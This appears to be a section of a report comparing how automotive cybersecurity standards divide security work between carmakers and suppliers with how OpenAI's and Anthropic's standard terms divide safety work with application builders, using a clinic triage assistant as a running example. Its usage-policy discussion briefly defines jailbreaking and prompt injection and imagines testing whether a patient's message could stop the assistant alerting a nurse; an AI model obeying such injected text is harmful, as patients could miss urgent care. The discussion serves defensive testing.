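| Validation report | Manufacturer | The manufacturer may run its own attack tests |
| Incident response plan | Supplier | None |
| Procedures for announcing the end of security support | Both | Each company tells the other about changes that limit its ability to react |

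The supplier alone is responsible for most of the work on the part. It chooses the coding rules, records the weaknesses it finds during development, and tests the part. It also writes the security case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The manufacturer is responsible for validation, which means checking in the vehicle whether the security goals were right and whether the car meets them.

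The supplier's tests may include fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzz testing of a Bluetooth connection might produce an oversized contact photograph, for example. VDA lists fuzz testing only as an example, so a manufacturer that wants a particular test needs to write it into the agreement. According to the matrix, the manufacturer may have to hire suppliers to carry out extra tests.

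The shared rows need more explanation than the others. When both companies monitor for new vulnerabilities, each could assume the other is watching a particular mailing list. They also need to agree on triggers, the criteria for deciding whether news is relevant to the part. VDA's note on triggers calls for the companies to inform each other or agree about how much information is enough. Otherwise, a supplier could dismiss a report about an image library as irrelevant, and the manufacturer would never hear of it.

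The matrix also has a column for how much of each document the companies share. The supplier delivers the detailed security specification in full, and VDA recommends sharing it so that both companies can approve it. For most other documents, including the test reports, the entry is "short as deliverable and full at location". This appears to mean that the customer receives a summary and can read the complete document on the supplier's premises.

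That protects the supplier's trade secrets, but it makes checking harder. A manufacturer's engineer who visits for a day can see that a test took place and read the results, but will find it much harder to consult the report again a year later, when a new attack raises a question nobody thought of during the visit.

### Two risk assessments of the same part

The row for threat analysis and risk assessment is the most complicated, because neither company has all the information the assessment needs. Engineers first identify what is worth protecting and what harm an attack could do. They then work out, step by step, how an attacker might cause that harm. They rate how feasible each attack is and how severe its effects would be, and combine the two ratings to judge the risk.

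The supplier usually knows more about how feasible an attack is, because it wrote or bought the software that an attacker would have to get through. The manufacturer usually knows more about how severe the attack would be, because it knows what the part connects to. The same flaw in an infotainment unit is a nuisance if the unit can only play music, but dangerous if the unit can reach the steering. Knowledge of the risk is similarly divided between the clinic's model provider and application builder.

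VDA deals with this by having each company make an assessment. The manufacturer assesses the risks, sets security goals, and turns them into a security concept with requirements for individual parts. The supplier has its own generic assessment of the part, based on assumptions about the cars that might use it. The supplier uses this assessment to check the manufacturer's, then the goals and the concept.

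Suppose a manufacturer orders an infotainment unit for a new car, and the manufacturer's assessment focuses on stopping the unit from sending commands to the brakes. The supplier's generic assessment also includes an attack in which someone pairs a phone and listens to conversations through the microphone. The supplier compares the two assessments, finds no goal that covers eavesdropping, and tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then add a goal, or accept the risk and write down why.

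The comparison can also reveal a wrong assumption by the supplier, for example that every car has a gateway, a device that filters messages between the infotainment unit and the brakes. If the new car model has no gateway, an attack the supplier rated as minor becomes serious. But the supplier can notice this only if the manufacturer tells it how the car's network is laid out, and the manufacturer may consider the layout confidential.

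VDA's matrix is not entirely clear about who is responsible for the risk assessment. The rows for clause 9, which covers the concept phase, make both companies responsible. The rows for clause 15, which breaks the same assessment into steps, make only the manufacturer responsible for each step and give the supplier a lesser role. But a note in the last of these rows makes the supplier responsible for assessing its component. The notes suggest a sensible reading, with the manufacturer responsible for the car's assessment and the supplier for the component's, but two companies that copied the table without discussing it could easily disagree later.

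### Companies outside the agreement

An interface agreement binds only the two companies that sign it. If a tier-1 supplier buys Bluetooth software from a tier-2 supplier, the two need their own agreement, and VDA's matrix provides for this. The vehicle manufacturer is not a party to that agreement. Information about a flaw in that software therefore has to go through the tier-1 supplier, and each company decides how much to pass on unless its contract specifies this.

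VDA's assessment model does not require an interface agreement for deliverables without any support, such as free and open-source software. The volunteers who maintain an image library, for example, have promised nothing to a carmaker, so there is nobody to sign one. The company that puts the library into its product has to do the monitoring and testing itself. This seems reasonable, as long as that company knows what software it has included.

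After the sale, a driver may connect the car to other companies' products, such as a plug-in tracker, a phone app or a wall-mounted charger. Medam (2026) examines these cases under EU law in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (software-defined vehicles, whose functions depend largely on software). ISO/SAE 21434 defines only one route for exchanging vulnerability information, the interface agreement. Medam found no rule requiring the maker of a connected product to tell the vehicle manufacturer about a flaw, unless a contract does.

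Medam classified 75 products, and only 11 of them clearly belonged to an approved vehicle or to the manufacturer's own security system. Medam took the products from hacking-contest targets and security notices, partly by searching for charging equipment, so these figures are not an estimate for the whole market. An earlier study that Medam cites does show that makers can be hard to reach. Wen and colleagues examined 77 plug-in devices sold in the United States and could not find a contact for the makers of 30 of them.

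### Supplier security before the standard

The best-known figures on how car companies dealt with their suppliers' security predate ISO/SAE 21434. They come from the Ponemon Institute's *Securing the Modern Vehicle*, which reports a survey that SAE and the software company Synopsys commissioned. The 593 respondents, who answered in July and August 2018, worked on or assessed the security of car parts. Almost half worked for vehicle manufacturers, and most of the others for tier-1 or tier-2 suppliers.

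Of the respondents, 73% rated their concern about the security of third-party technology at seven or more out of ten, while 52% rated their concern about their own company's products that high. Yet only 44% said their company imposed security requirements on its suppliers.

Those 44% could choose several answers about how their companies made sure that suppliers complied:

| Method | Share of those whose companies imposed requirements |
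|---|---|
| Suppliers assess themselves and provide evidence | 51% |
| Supplier agreements contain explicit security requirements | 49% |
| The company assesses suppliers directly | 38% |
| A third party assesses suppliers | 25% |
| No formal process | 40% |

So only about 22% of all respondents worked for a company that both imposed requirements and wrote them into its agreements with suppliers. At many of the other companies, a supplier might learn what the customer wanted from a presentation or an email, with no formal check on whether it had complied.

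Suppliers were also less prepared than manufacturers. Among respondents from suppliers, 41% said their company had no established product security team or programme, compared with 18% at manufacturers. Only 19% of all respondents reported fuzz testing, and 18% reported software composition analysis, which identifies the third-party components in a program. Both would help with a flaw like the one in the MIB3 unit.

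The Ponemon Institute invited 15,900 people, and fewer than one in 25 ended up in the final sample. People already worried about security may have been more likely to answer. The survey counted people rather than companies, so several respondents could have described the same company. Of the respondents, 60% worked for companies based in the United States. Synopsys sold software-testing tools and stood to gain if companies decided they tested too little.

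Still, the survey is a useful baseline. It suggests that security requirements in supplier contracts were far from universal in 2018, when neither the standard nor Regulation 155 was in place. Asking the same questions today could help show whether such contracts have become more common, although an increase would not prove that they work.

### Working with the agreements

*A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes a tier-1 supplier's first few months of applying the standard. The supplier found it hard to estimate the impact of threats and the resulting risk, and to rate the feasibility of attacks realistically and consistently. It also ran into limits in technical communication with its customers.

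One would expect these difficulties if a supplier has to judge the severity of an attack without knowing the car. But this is one supplier's account of a time when everybody was new to the standard, and some of the trouble may have gone away as engineers gained experience. However, experience would not give a supplier the information about the car that a particular customer has chosen to keep secret.

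Grimm and colleagues found related problems a year later, drawing on several years of work in industry projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. One problem was that companies were unsure whether the supplier, the customer or both should carry out the risk assessment. The answer could depend on whether the supplier had developed the part for a particular car.

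Another problem was that customers and suppliers typically shared only the bare minimum, according to Grimm and colleagues, because a risk assessment describes how to attack the product and can reveal a lot about its design. But an accurate assessment needs some of that information, such as where the part will operate or which steps an attacker must already have completed.

Companies also had trouble combining the assessments they did share. The standard lets each company choose its own method, and most had developed their own version. Grimm and colleagues knew of no common format for exchanging the results. If a supplier rates an attack as "medium", the manufacturer cannot simply copy the rating into its own table, because "medium" may mean something else there.

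They recommend that the interface agreement specify which information the companies will share and how. If the companies exchange results, the agreement should also specify how to produce them. This would take little work compared with rebuilding an assessment halfway through a project. But the companies would have to plan the exchange before they know what the assessment will find, and a supplier might still refuse to reveal an embarrassing weakness.

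A risk assessment also goes out of date. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep theirs current, but the standard places the assessment in the concept phase and mentions later updates to threat scenarios only in a side note. An agreement that follows the standard closely could therefore assign the first assessment without specifying who must repeat it when researchers publish a new attack three years later.

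Grimm and colleagues can show that these problems existed in the projects they knew, but they do not report how many companies had them or which came up most often. The car industry had less experience with handling vulnerabilities and incidents, so for these tasks Grimm and colleagues instead compared the text of ISO/SAE 21434 with older guidance for office computer systems and looked for missing steps.

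### Gaps inside the manufacturer

A good contract with a supplier does not help much if the information gets lost inside the manufacturer. *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry*, from the German applied security institute Fraunhofer AISEC, is based on interviews with experts from six vehicle manufacturers about how their engineering, production and server divisions worked together. Four of the six had some strategy for managing security risks across divisions, but even they often applied it inconsistently.

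Divisions used different words for the same things and different scales for rating risks. Some kept their assessments in spreadsheets and others in specialised programs. The divisions rarely told each other what they had assumed about the rest of the company, or what damage they thought an attack could do. All the interviewees thought a common approach would bring large benefits, but said combining data from so many tools was technically difficult.

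Over-the-air updates show how this can go wrong. The production division loads cryptographic keys into the car's computers, the server division protects the keys that sign the updates, and the engineering division makes the car check each signature. If any division fails at its task, an attacker may be able to install malicious software. A supplier might correctly state in its documents that its unit is safe only if the signing keys are secure, but that warning is of little use if the engineers who ordered the unit never pass it on to the server division.

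The interviews show that people may not share what they know even when they work for the same company. VDA notes that a company can manage its internal suppliers in the same way as external ones, and an interface agreement between two divisions might be worth the effort. The same could apply to an AI company whose application team builds on a model from another team in the company. The interviews did not cover contracts with suppliers, however, so they are not evidence about how well interface agreements work. Six manufacturers are also too few to show how common the problems are in the industry.

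### Cars that several companies develop together

The interface agreement suits a project in which one company orders a part and another delivers it. It works less well when several companies develop software together, and Oka and Vinzenz argue that no organisation can deal with the resulting security problems alone.

They propose that manufacturers, suppliers, engineering firms and technology providers share responsibility at every stage, from design to after release. The companies would use common development frameworks, report problems in a standard way, and keep cooperating on security once the cars are on sale. It would no longer be enough for each company to do monitoring only for itself.

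This would deal with some of the problems that Grimm and colleagues describe, particularly the lack of a common way to exchange results. A standard report format would also save a supplier from explaining the same flaw differently to each customer. But to avoid the many-hands problem, a joint project would still need a row for each task and a named company in each row. The proposal may work well, but that would have to be shown in actual projects.

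Frequent releases also make milestones harder to use. If a supplier delivers one finished unit, the manufacturer can ask for the test report on delivery, but when the software changes every two weeks, the agreement has to specify which changes require new tests and how quickly the manufacturer needs the results. In the 2018 survey, only 29% of the respondents who answered a question about the timing of suppliers' security assurance said their company asked for it every time the code changed, while a third said once a year.

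### Whether the agreements reduce vulnerabilities

None of these studies measures whether interface agreements lead to fewer vulnerabilities in cars. The survey covered opinions and practices, and Greiner et al. and Grimm et al. described difficulties in projects. Neither a company's complaints about the process nor a fully completed matrix shows whether its cars became safer.

Measuring the effect would be difficult. Researchers could count the vulnerabilities in parts from before and after 2021, but the standard arrived at about the same time as Regulation 155, so they would struggle to separate their effects. A rise in known flaws might also mean only that more people were looking. Comparing parts with detailed agreements to parts with vague ones would be better, but companies keep these contracts confidential. More careful companies probably also write more detailed agreements, and their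 parts might be safer anyway.

It is also too early to judge the standard by some of the published flaws. ISO/SAE 21434 applies to parts whose development or modification began after its publication in August 2021. Cars with the vulnerable MIB3 unit were already on sale in 2022, so the companies probably designed the unit before the standard was published. The flaw therefore does not show that a clause 7 agreement failed.

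Researchers might learn more from the tasks that an agreement assigns directly. They could compare how long suppliers take to tell their customers about a flaw, or check whether manufacturers can name the third-party software in a unit without asking. They could also give two teams the same part to assess, let only one see the other company's assumptions, and count the attacks each team misses. These measures would show whether the contract gets information to the people who need it, but they would not prove that fewer drivers come to harm.

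## What AI providers' contracts assign today

A company that builds an application on a commercial AI model usually accepts the provider's standard terms, often by clicking a button, whereas a carmaker that orders an infotainment unit can negotiate an interface agreement with its supplier. Under the AI provider's terms, the customer has to check whether the model's answers suit its purpose and arrange human review for risky uses. The provider mainly promises to run the service, protect data, and defend the customer against lawsuits over intellectual property, such as copyright.

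### The documents

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each spread their terms across several documents. A main contract covers payment and liability, a usage policy lists forbidden and restricted uses, and further terms cover particular services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect as soon as a customer accepts them online or starts using the service. They make the *Usage Policy* and *Service Specific Terms* part of the same contract.

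OpenAI issued one version of its main contract, the Services Agreement, in May 2025, and a newer one took effect in January 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, quotes clauses on service reductions and excluded damages from the newer version, and they match the older one. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and *Service terms* (2026) changed in November 2026, and ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's current usage policy to the same month.

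The table compares the two companies' terms, using the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other company's costs if an outsider sues it.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The customer alone must evaluate whether output is accurate and suits its use | The customer must evaluate whether output suits its use |
| Safeguards for users | The customer is responsible for what users do through its application | The customer must warn users to check facts, and chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
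| Human review | Required for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | A qualified person must review high-risk recommendations |
| Notice of model changes | An email if an update materially reduces functionality | No promise in the commercial terms |
| Notice of faults in the model | No promise | No promise in the commercial terms |
| Warranty | The service will broadly match its documentation | None for the service, which comes "as is" |
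| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments, with exceptions | Twelve months' fees, except for indemnities |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims related to inputs, other customer data or prohibited uses |

### Testing

It makes sense for the application builder to test the finished product, since it knows what the product is for. But VDA's responsibility matrix for car projects also requires the supplier to test its own part and let the customer see the results. Neither AI provider's main contract contains a similar duty.

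OpenAI publishes information about what its systems can and cannot do. Its agreement also lets a customer request audit reports once a year, but these cover security policies and controls. The builder of the clinic's appointment assistant could learn from the reports how OpenAI protects patients' data, but not how well the model recognises the symptoms of a heart attack.

The usage policies may also restrict the builder's own tests. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" without defining the term, but allows model evaluation and benchmarking. Anthropic bans jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and prompt injection (slipping instructions into material the model reads) unless the customer has prior authorisation.

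A careful builder would want to test whether an instruction in a patient's message could stop the assistant from alerting the nurse. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on bypassing Claude's safeguards could cover that test. Anthropic's rules on hacking allow people to test systems they own, but the ban is in a different part of the policy.

Without the bans, anyone caught asking for dangerous instructions could claim to be running a test. The providers may well tolerate a builder's ordinary tests of its own product. In a car project, the companies could agree in advance on who may attack which part and when, using one row of the responsibility matrix.

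Both providers also forbid reverse engineering, which means trying to work out how their systems function inside. The PerfektBlue researchers had compiled code to examine, but a builder that uses a model through an API can only study the model's answers.

### Human review

Anthropic lists eleven areas in which a recommendation about an individual counts as high-risk, including medicine, credit and hiring. A qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it or gives it to the individual as advice. The reviewer must have the authority to change it and remains responsible for its accuracy. The individual must also be told that AI was involved.

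The medical category includes interpreting someone's symptoms to decide how urgent they are. The clinic's assistant does roughly this when it reads that a patient's chest feels tight and chooses between alerting a nurse and offering an appointment. If the policy applies, a nurse or doctor would have had to check that choice before the assistant offered her an appointment next Thursday, and would probably have caught the mistake. But checking every such message would remove much of the reason for buying the assistant.

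The builder could reply that its product only books appointments. Anthropic exempts software that applies a fixed rule without letting the model judge the individual. Software that sends every message containing the word "chest" to a nurse might qualify, but software that lets the model decide how serious a message sounds would not.

The policy also leaves open whether the builder or the clinic must provide the reviewer. Anthropic places the duty on "users", a term it uses for developers, businesses and the people who use products built on Claude. Because the builder cannot assign work to the clinic's nurses and the clinic cannot add a review screen to the assistant, they would have to divide the task in their own contract.

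OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in medicine and other sensitive areas without human review. It also prohibits AI tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The builder has more room to decide what counts as appropriate, but can be less sure that OpenAI will agree. OpenAI also says that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that customers must comply with the laws on medical use.

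### Notice of changes and faults

Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI emails a customer if an update materially reduces the service's functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and has to give 30 days' notice if it does.

This may not help with the clinic's problem. An update could make the model better at filling appointment slots but slightly worse at detecting urgent messages. OpenAI could reasonably consider that an improvement, so the builder might never get an email. Even if it did, five business days would be very little time to choose and test another model for a medical product.

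Anthropic's commercial terms contain no promise about changes to its models. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice before it ends a contract without cause or changes the terms, unless a change in the law requires a faster update. A customer therefore has a firmer right to notice of a new arbitration clause than of a change in how the model responds when a user mentions chest pain. Either provider may announce model changes elsewhere, but a customer would have trouble relying on an announcement that the contract does not require.

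Data protection is a partial exception. OpenAI (2025) attaches a data processing addendum to its agreement, and in the copy for US government customers, OpenAI promises to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it. The builder would hear quickly if someone stole the patients' messages, but nothing in the agreement would require OpenAI to tell the builder if it found that a model often underestimated heart symptoms.

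Information about faults may not reach the provider either. Customers must promptly report a compromised account to both companies. Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate or harmful answers by email or with a feedback button, but does not require it. A clinic that notices a missed urgent message might complain only to the company that sold it the assistant.

A provider may also have to cut off access suddenly. Anthropic can suspend a customer for reasons including an attack on its services, a breach of its policies, or the loss of a supplier it needs to provide those services. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer, but accepts no liability for the consequences of the suspension. The clinic therefore needs a fallback, such as sending every message to the nurse.

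### Warranties, caps and indemnities

The two companies' warranties differ more than their other terms. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, which could help a customer if the documentation makes a specific claim. OpenAI does not guarantee accurate output or promise to correct defects. Anthropic offers no comparable warranty.

If the builder pays its provider $2,000 a month, the cap limits most claims against the provider to $24,000. Both contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If a fault in the model forced the builder to withdraw the assistant and half its customers left, the builder could not recover the lost business, and its direct costs might exceed the cap. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

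The cap protects the customer too, but in neither contract does it apply to indemnities. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer must cover third-party claims related to its application. If the patient sued OpenAI over the missed message, the builder might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, without the twelve-month limit. The clause has no exception for a fault in the model itself. (The contract between the two companies does not decide what the patient can claim.)

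Anthropic's version is narrower. The customer must cover claims related to prohibited uses and to inputs, which include what the application's users type. The patient's message is an input, so Anthropic could argue that a claim about the model's answer is "related" to an input. The clause may be aimed at customers who submit stolen or private material, but its wording is open to dispute. The clause does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or the law.

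In return, both providers cover claims that their services infringe intellectual property. This helps with copyright claims but not with medical mistakes. The coverage also has exceptions. Anthropic does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from combining Claude with somebody else's technology, which most applications do in some way.

OpenAI excludes claims over output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives customers a financial reason to use those features, at least for copyright. The same approach might work for other risks. For example, a provider could accept a higher liability cap for customers who run an agreed set of medical tests before each release.

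Builders get even less protection when they use test versions of products. Anthropic limits its liability for these to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is lower, and owes no indemnity. A builder that puts a test version of a model into a clinic therefore bears nearly all the financial risk divided between the two companies.

### How the terms have changed

OpenAI used to review developers' applications itself. The changelog in its usage policies describes an "App Review" process in early 2022. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications. It switched to monitoring for violations with automated and manual methods.

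OpenAI would have known about the clinic's assistant if it had been registered. Reviewing every application would be a huge task today, though a register of medical applications might be manageable. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced an approval requirement for platforms that give other companies direct access to its models. The requirement does not cover a product merely because it uses an OpenAI model.

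Anthropic's rules on human review have changed repeatedly. An earlier policy required a qualified professional to review content before it reached consumers. Anthropic later clarified that its high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, so it also covers an employer that uses Claude internally to rank job applicants.

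OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The 2026 version refers to "actions", which include transactions and submissions. The broader word fits AI agents better, since an agent can file a form or make a payment without anyone calling it a decision.

The financial terms have barely changed. An older contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, already had the twelve-month cap, the warranty based on documentation, and the customer's indemnity for its applications. It also called for customers to evaluate output "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The 2025 agreement dropped that phrase and left human review to the usage policies.

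### Bargaining power

Unlike a carmaker, an application builder rarely gets to write the requirements. OpenAI's agreement voids any safety requirements that the builder adds in a purchase order. OpenAI and Anthropic can also change their standard terms by giving notice.

Anthropic's terms include a clause under which courts should read them "with neither party considered the drafter". Courts often resolve an unclear clause against the company that wrote it. This clause is meant to take that advantage away from customers, who normally had no part in writing the terms.

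Providers have good reasons to use standard terms. They could not negotiate separately with every small company that wants an API key, and their prices would rise if they tried. The builder also gets a model it could never afford to commission. Still, a customer who spends $2,000 a month lacks the bargaining power to demand test reports or advance notice of updates.

Large customers can get different terms. OpenAI's agreement gives priority to the order form, where the parties can record special conditions. Later changes to the standard terms generally do not affect an order form that both parties have signed, but customers who bought through an automated web page do not have this protection.

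The clearest example of a changed contract is the version for US government customers, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026. OpenAI conceded several points in it:

| Subject | Standard agreement, May 2025 | US government version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material reduction in the service | OpenAI notifies the customer, who may leave | Needs the government's consent |
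| Changes to the contract | OpenAI can make them by giving notice | Material changes need both signatures |
| Claims over the customer's applications | The customer indemnifies OpenAI | No indemnity, but the customer warrants that its applications will not cause such claims |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments, with exceptions | Also excludes injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence |
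| Evaluating output | The customer alone | The customer alone |

Bargaining power is only part of the explanation. According to the government addendum, some of the standard terms conflict with procurement law, so OpenAI had to change them to make the sale. Even the US government remains solely responsible for evaluating the output, and it has no contractual right to OpenAI's safety test results or to a warning when OpenAI finds a dangerous fault.

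The same contract includes something closer to a list of tasks for services accredited under FedRAMP, the US programme for assessing the security of cloud services. A government chatbot must stick to certain topics or base its answers on trusted documents. The customer must moderate its content, using OpenAI's tool or another one, and tell OpenAI about notable spikes in severe abuse. A person must also check AI-written code before it is used. These rules specify who acts and, for abuse, whom to inform. Other customers could use similar rules, but nearly all of these tasks fall on the customer.

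The terms of other large deals are less public. ServiceNow, which sells business software, signed a three-year contract for OpenAI's models in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership contract in April, at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Companies of this size can evidently negotiate, but without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether they negotiated how to divide safety work or only prices and access.

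A builder can also buy a model through a cloud company. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which host the model. This may suit a builder that already has a contract with Amazon or Google, but it involves a third company. The builder must follow the cloud company's policies as well as Anthropic's, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the cloud platform. If the assistant began behaving differently, the builder would first have to find out whether the model or the platform had changed.

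### What EU law requires between companies

A small builder that cannot negotiate for information may still have a legal right to it. Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, and Annex XII lists its minimum contents. These include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, architecture and number of parameters, the tools needed to integrate it, and information about its training and testing data.

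The list does not mention test results. A builder could argue that Article 53's general duty to explain the model's abilities and limits covers its error rate on medical questions. But a provider could supply every item in the annex without revealing that rate.

Article 25(4) goes further for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies it with an AI system, tools, services, components or processes. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This is much closer to an interface agreement, and the duty applies to both the supplier and its customer. Article 25(4), like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, does not apply yet.

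OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms are written agreements, but they would probably not be enough on their own, because they contain many restrictions on the customer and little about the help it will get. If the clinic's assistant counts as high-risk, its builder would have reason to ask for an addendum covering test results, notice of updates and a contact for urgent faults. The provider could instead refuse to sell for high-risk uses, leaving the builder fewer models to choose from.

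Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, much as VDA requires no interface agreement with the volunteers who maintain an image library. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even open ones. It is hard to see how the requirement will work for a model that anyone can download, because the only agreement may be a licence and the model's developer may never learn who the customers are.

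The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. Good terms could save small builders from drafting their own, and would give them something to cite when a provider insists on its standard contract, though the provider could still decline them.

### The clinic's tasks under these contracts

A sensible rule is to give each task to the company that has the information and ability to do it. The next table compares this rule with how the standard terms assign tasks when the assistant runs on an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

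| Task | Who can do it best | What the provider's standard terms assign |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model on medical questions | Model provider and fine-tuner | No duty on the provider to test for this use |
| Test the assistant with urgent messages | Application builder, with examples from the clinic | The provider's customer |
| Review the assistant's choices | Clinic | The provider's customer and, under Anthropic's policy, its users |
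| Warn of a change in the model | Model provider | OpenAI, if functionality drops materially |
| Report a missed urgent message | Clinic | Nobody, though Anthropic invites reports |
| Correct the model | Model provider | Nobody |

The terms match the rule fairly well for tests of the finished assistant and worst for work that only the provider can do.

If the fine-tuner bought access to the original model and sells the medical version to the builder, the provider's customer is the fine-tuner, not the builder. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to outsiders, so any warning about an update would go to the fine-tuner. The warning would reach the builder and the clinic only if each company passed it on, as with news of a flaw in a tier-2 supplier's software.

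## Testing a component before its use is known

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms leave customers to test whether a model suits their purpose. One reason is that the provider finishes the model before it knows about products like the clinic's assistant. Companies that make chips and operating systems for cars have the same problem, and ISO/SAE 21434 has a procedure for them. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how customers will use the part, develops and tests the part to match, and gives the assumptions to customers. Each customer then checks them against the real product.

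### Custom, out-of-context and off-the-shelf parts

ISO/SAE 21434 defines "out-of-context" as "not developed in the context of a specific item". An item is the equipment and software that perform one vehicle function, such as braking. A microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, can be an out-of-context component if its maker designs it for many uses before signing any customer contract.

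A carmaker that orders a custom part, such as an infotainment unit for a new model, can tell the supplier what the part will connect to and which attacks it must withstand. The maker of an out-of-context component develops it before having a customer, so it has to imagine a likely one and derive the requirements from that.

An off-the-shelf component, such as an open-source library, is also generic, and the customer can use it without changing its design or code. But its maker may not have followed the standard, so there may be no written assumptions to check. The customer has to gather whatever security documents exist, decide whether the component suits the product, and do any missing security work itself.

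WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *Performing the Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA) Analysis Out Of Context* explains that a customer can combine the two approaches, depending on how it builds the component into its product. Either way, the customer inherits the component's risks and has to look for gaps in the supplier's work, according to Packt's *Acquisition and integration of supplier components*.

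Engineers who try to prevent dangerous malfunctions have a similar concept, the "safety element out of context". Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that this approach lets a supplier develop a part before the design of the surrounding product is complete, and reuse the part in several products. The chip maker Renesas gives operating systems as a typical example and says customers may use such an element if they can establish that its assumptions hold.

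### From the supplier's assumptions to the real car

The supplier documents its assumptions about the component's intended use and surroundings, including its connections to other parts, and bases the security requirements on them. When a customer builds the component into a product, the standard requires someone to validate those assumptions and the supplier's security claims. If an assumption is false, the companies can change either the component or the product around it.

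The supplier can verify that its component meets the written requirements, but it cannot do the later validation without a particular vehicle. For example, a supplier might show that its chip rejects unsigned software without knowing whether the car also needs protection against eavesdropping.

Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, takes responsibility for the standard's clauses on product development, monitoring and maintenance. It leaves the concept phase, validation, production and the end of security support to the "system integrator", the company that builds the software into a product. The project considers the clause on interface agreements irrelevant because it has no customer relationship of that kind. So a supplier can publish a division of duties without a contract, although a carmaker would have trouble enforcing it.

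A check can also go out of date. Even if a component is unchanged, the standard calls for a new analysis when a company plans to reuse it in different surroundings or when relevant information, such as the known attacks, has changed.

### SAFERTOS: an operating system for unknown products

WITTENSTEIN sells SAFERTOS, a small operating system for devices that must react on time. The company wanted to analyse SAFERTOS's security risks but did not know what the devices would do or what they would connect to. So it drew a boundary around the connections between the SAFERTOS core and the customer's program, and looked for attacks across that boundary.

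WITTENSTEIN made three main assumptions about the customer's device. On starting, the device would check cryptographically that its software was genuine. It would have a memory protection unit, hardware that stops one program from writing into another's memory. Its processor would support privilege levels, which reserve the most powerful operations for trusted software. WITTENSTEIN classified these as "shared" requirements that the customer has to deal with. It excluded attacks by someone with physical access to the device from the analysis.

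A supplier that wanted to use SAFERTOS in a unit that unlocks car doors would check the start-up process and the processor against the three assumptions. If the processor had no memory protection unit, the supplier could choose another processor, separate the programs another way, or decide not to use SAFERTOS. It would also have to assess physical attacks itself, since a thief can get close to a car door.

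WITTENSTEIN could not judge how much harm an attack would do, so it assumed that every risk could affect safety, money, operation and privacy. It also assumed the worst case when rating the difficulty of an attack, in which the attacker has unlimited access and the system's details are public. The resulting risk rating was "severe".

That is cautious, but a flaw gets the same rating whether the software runs a seat heater or the brakes. A customer therefore cannot use the ratings to decide what to fix first, and has to redo them once it knows the product. The analysis did help WITTENSTEIN find general improvements, and the company developed an add-on that limits what each program may do and watches for signs of hacking. WITTENSTEIN's article advertises that add-on and describes no customer who checked the assumptions and found one to be false.

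### NXP's complaint about interface agreements

The chip maker NXP complains that carmakers and tier-1 suppliers usually buy generic chips as if they were custom parts. Some customers insist on an interface agreement, which NXP says adds little when the customer and chip maker did not develop the part together. Each customer also tends to have its own template, so NXP has to write the same information several times.

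Customers' requirements may also arrive too late. Customers usually start buying a generic chip after NXP has finished developing it, and then ask for its software to follow particular coding rules. Some even specify which version of a tool must check the code against those rules. Requirements can differ between customers, and making a separate version for each would defeat the purpose of a generic chip.

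NXP is a vendor and would save money by signing fewer agreements, but it is right that a contract cannot usefully assign design work that is already finished. However, an interface agreement also covers later work, such as watching for new vulnerabilities and telling customers about them, which a generic chip needs as much as a custom one. The supplier could publish one document for all customers with its assumptions, test results and a contact for security problems, and sign a short agreement with each customer about anything unusual.

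The supplier would have to explain in the document how it rated the risks. NXP warns that the three rating methods in the standard's guidance can give entirely different results for the same attack.

### What AI providers tell customers about their assumptions

A general-purpose model fits the definition of an out-of-context component fairly well, since the provider trains it for many uses before most customers know how they will use it. But the application builder has to treat it more like an off-the-shelf library, because the standard contracts do not include a list of assumptions for the builder to check.

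The usage policies' rules on medical use and human review come closest, but they don't include test results. The company building the clinic's assistant can learn from them that a nurse may have to check the assistant's choices, but not how many mistakes to expect.

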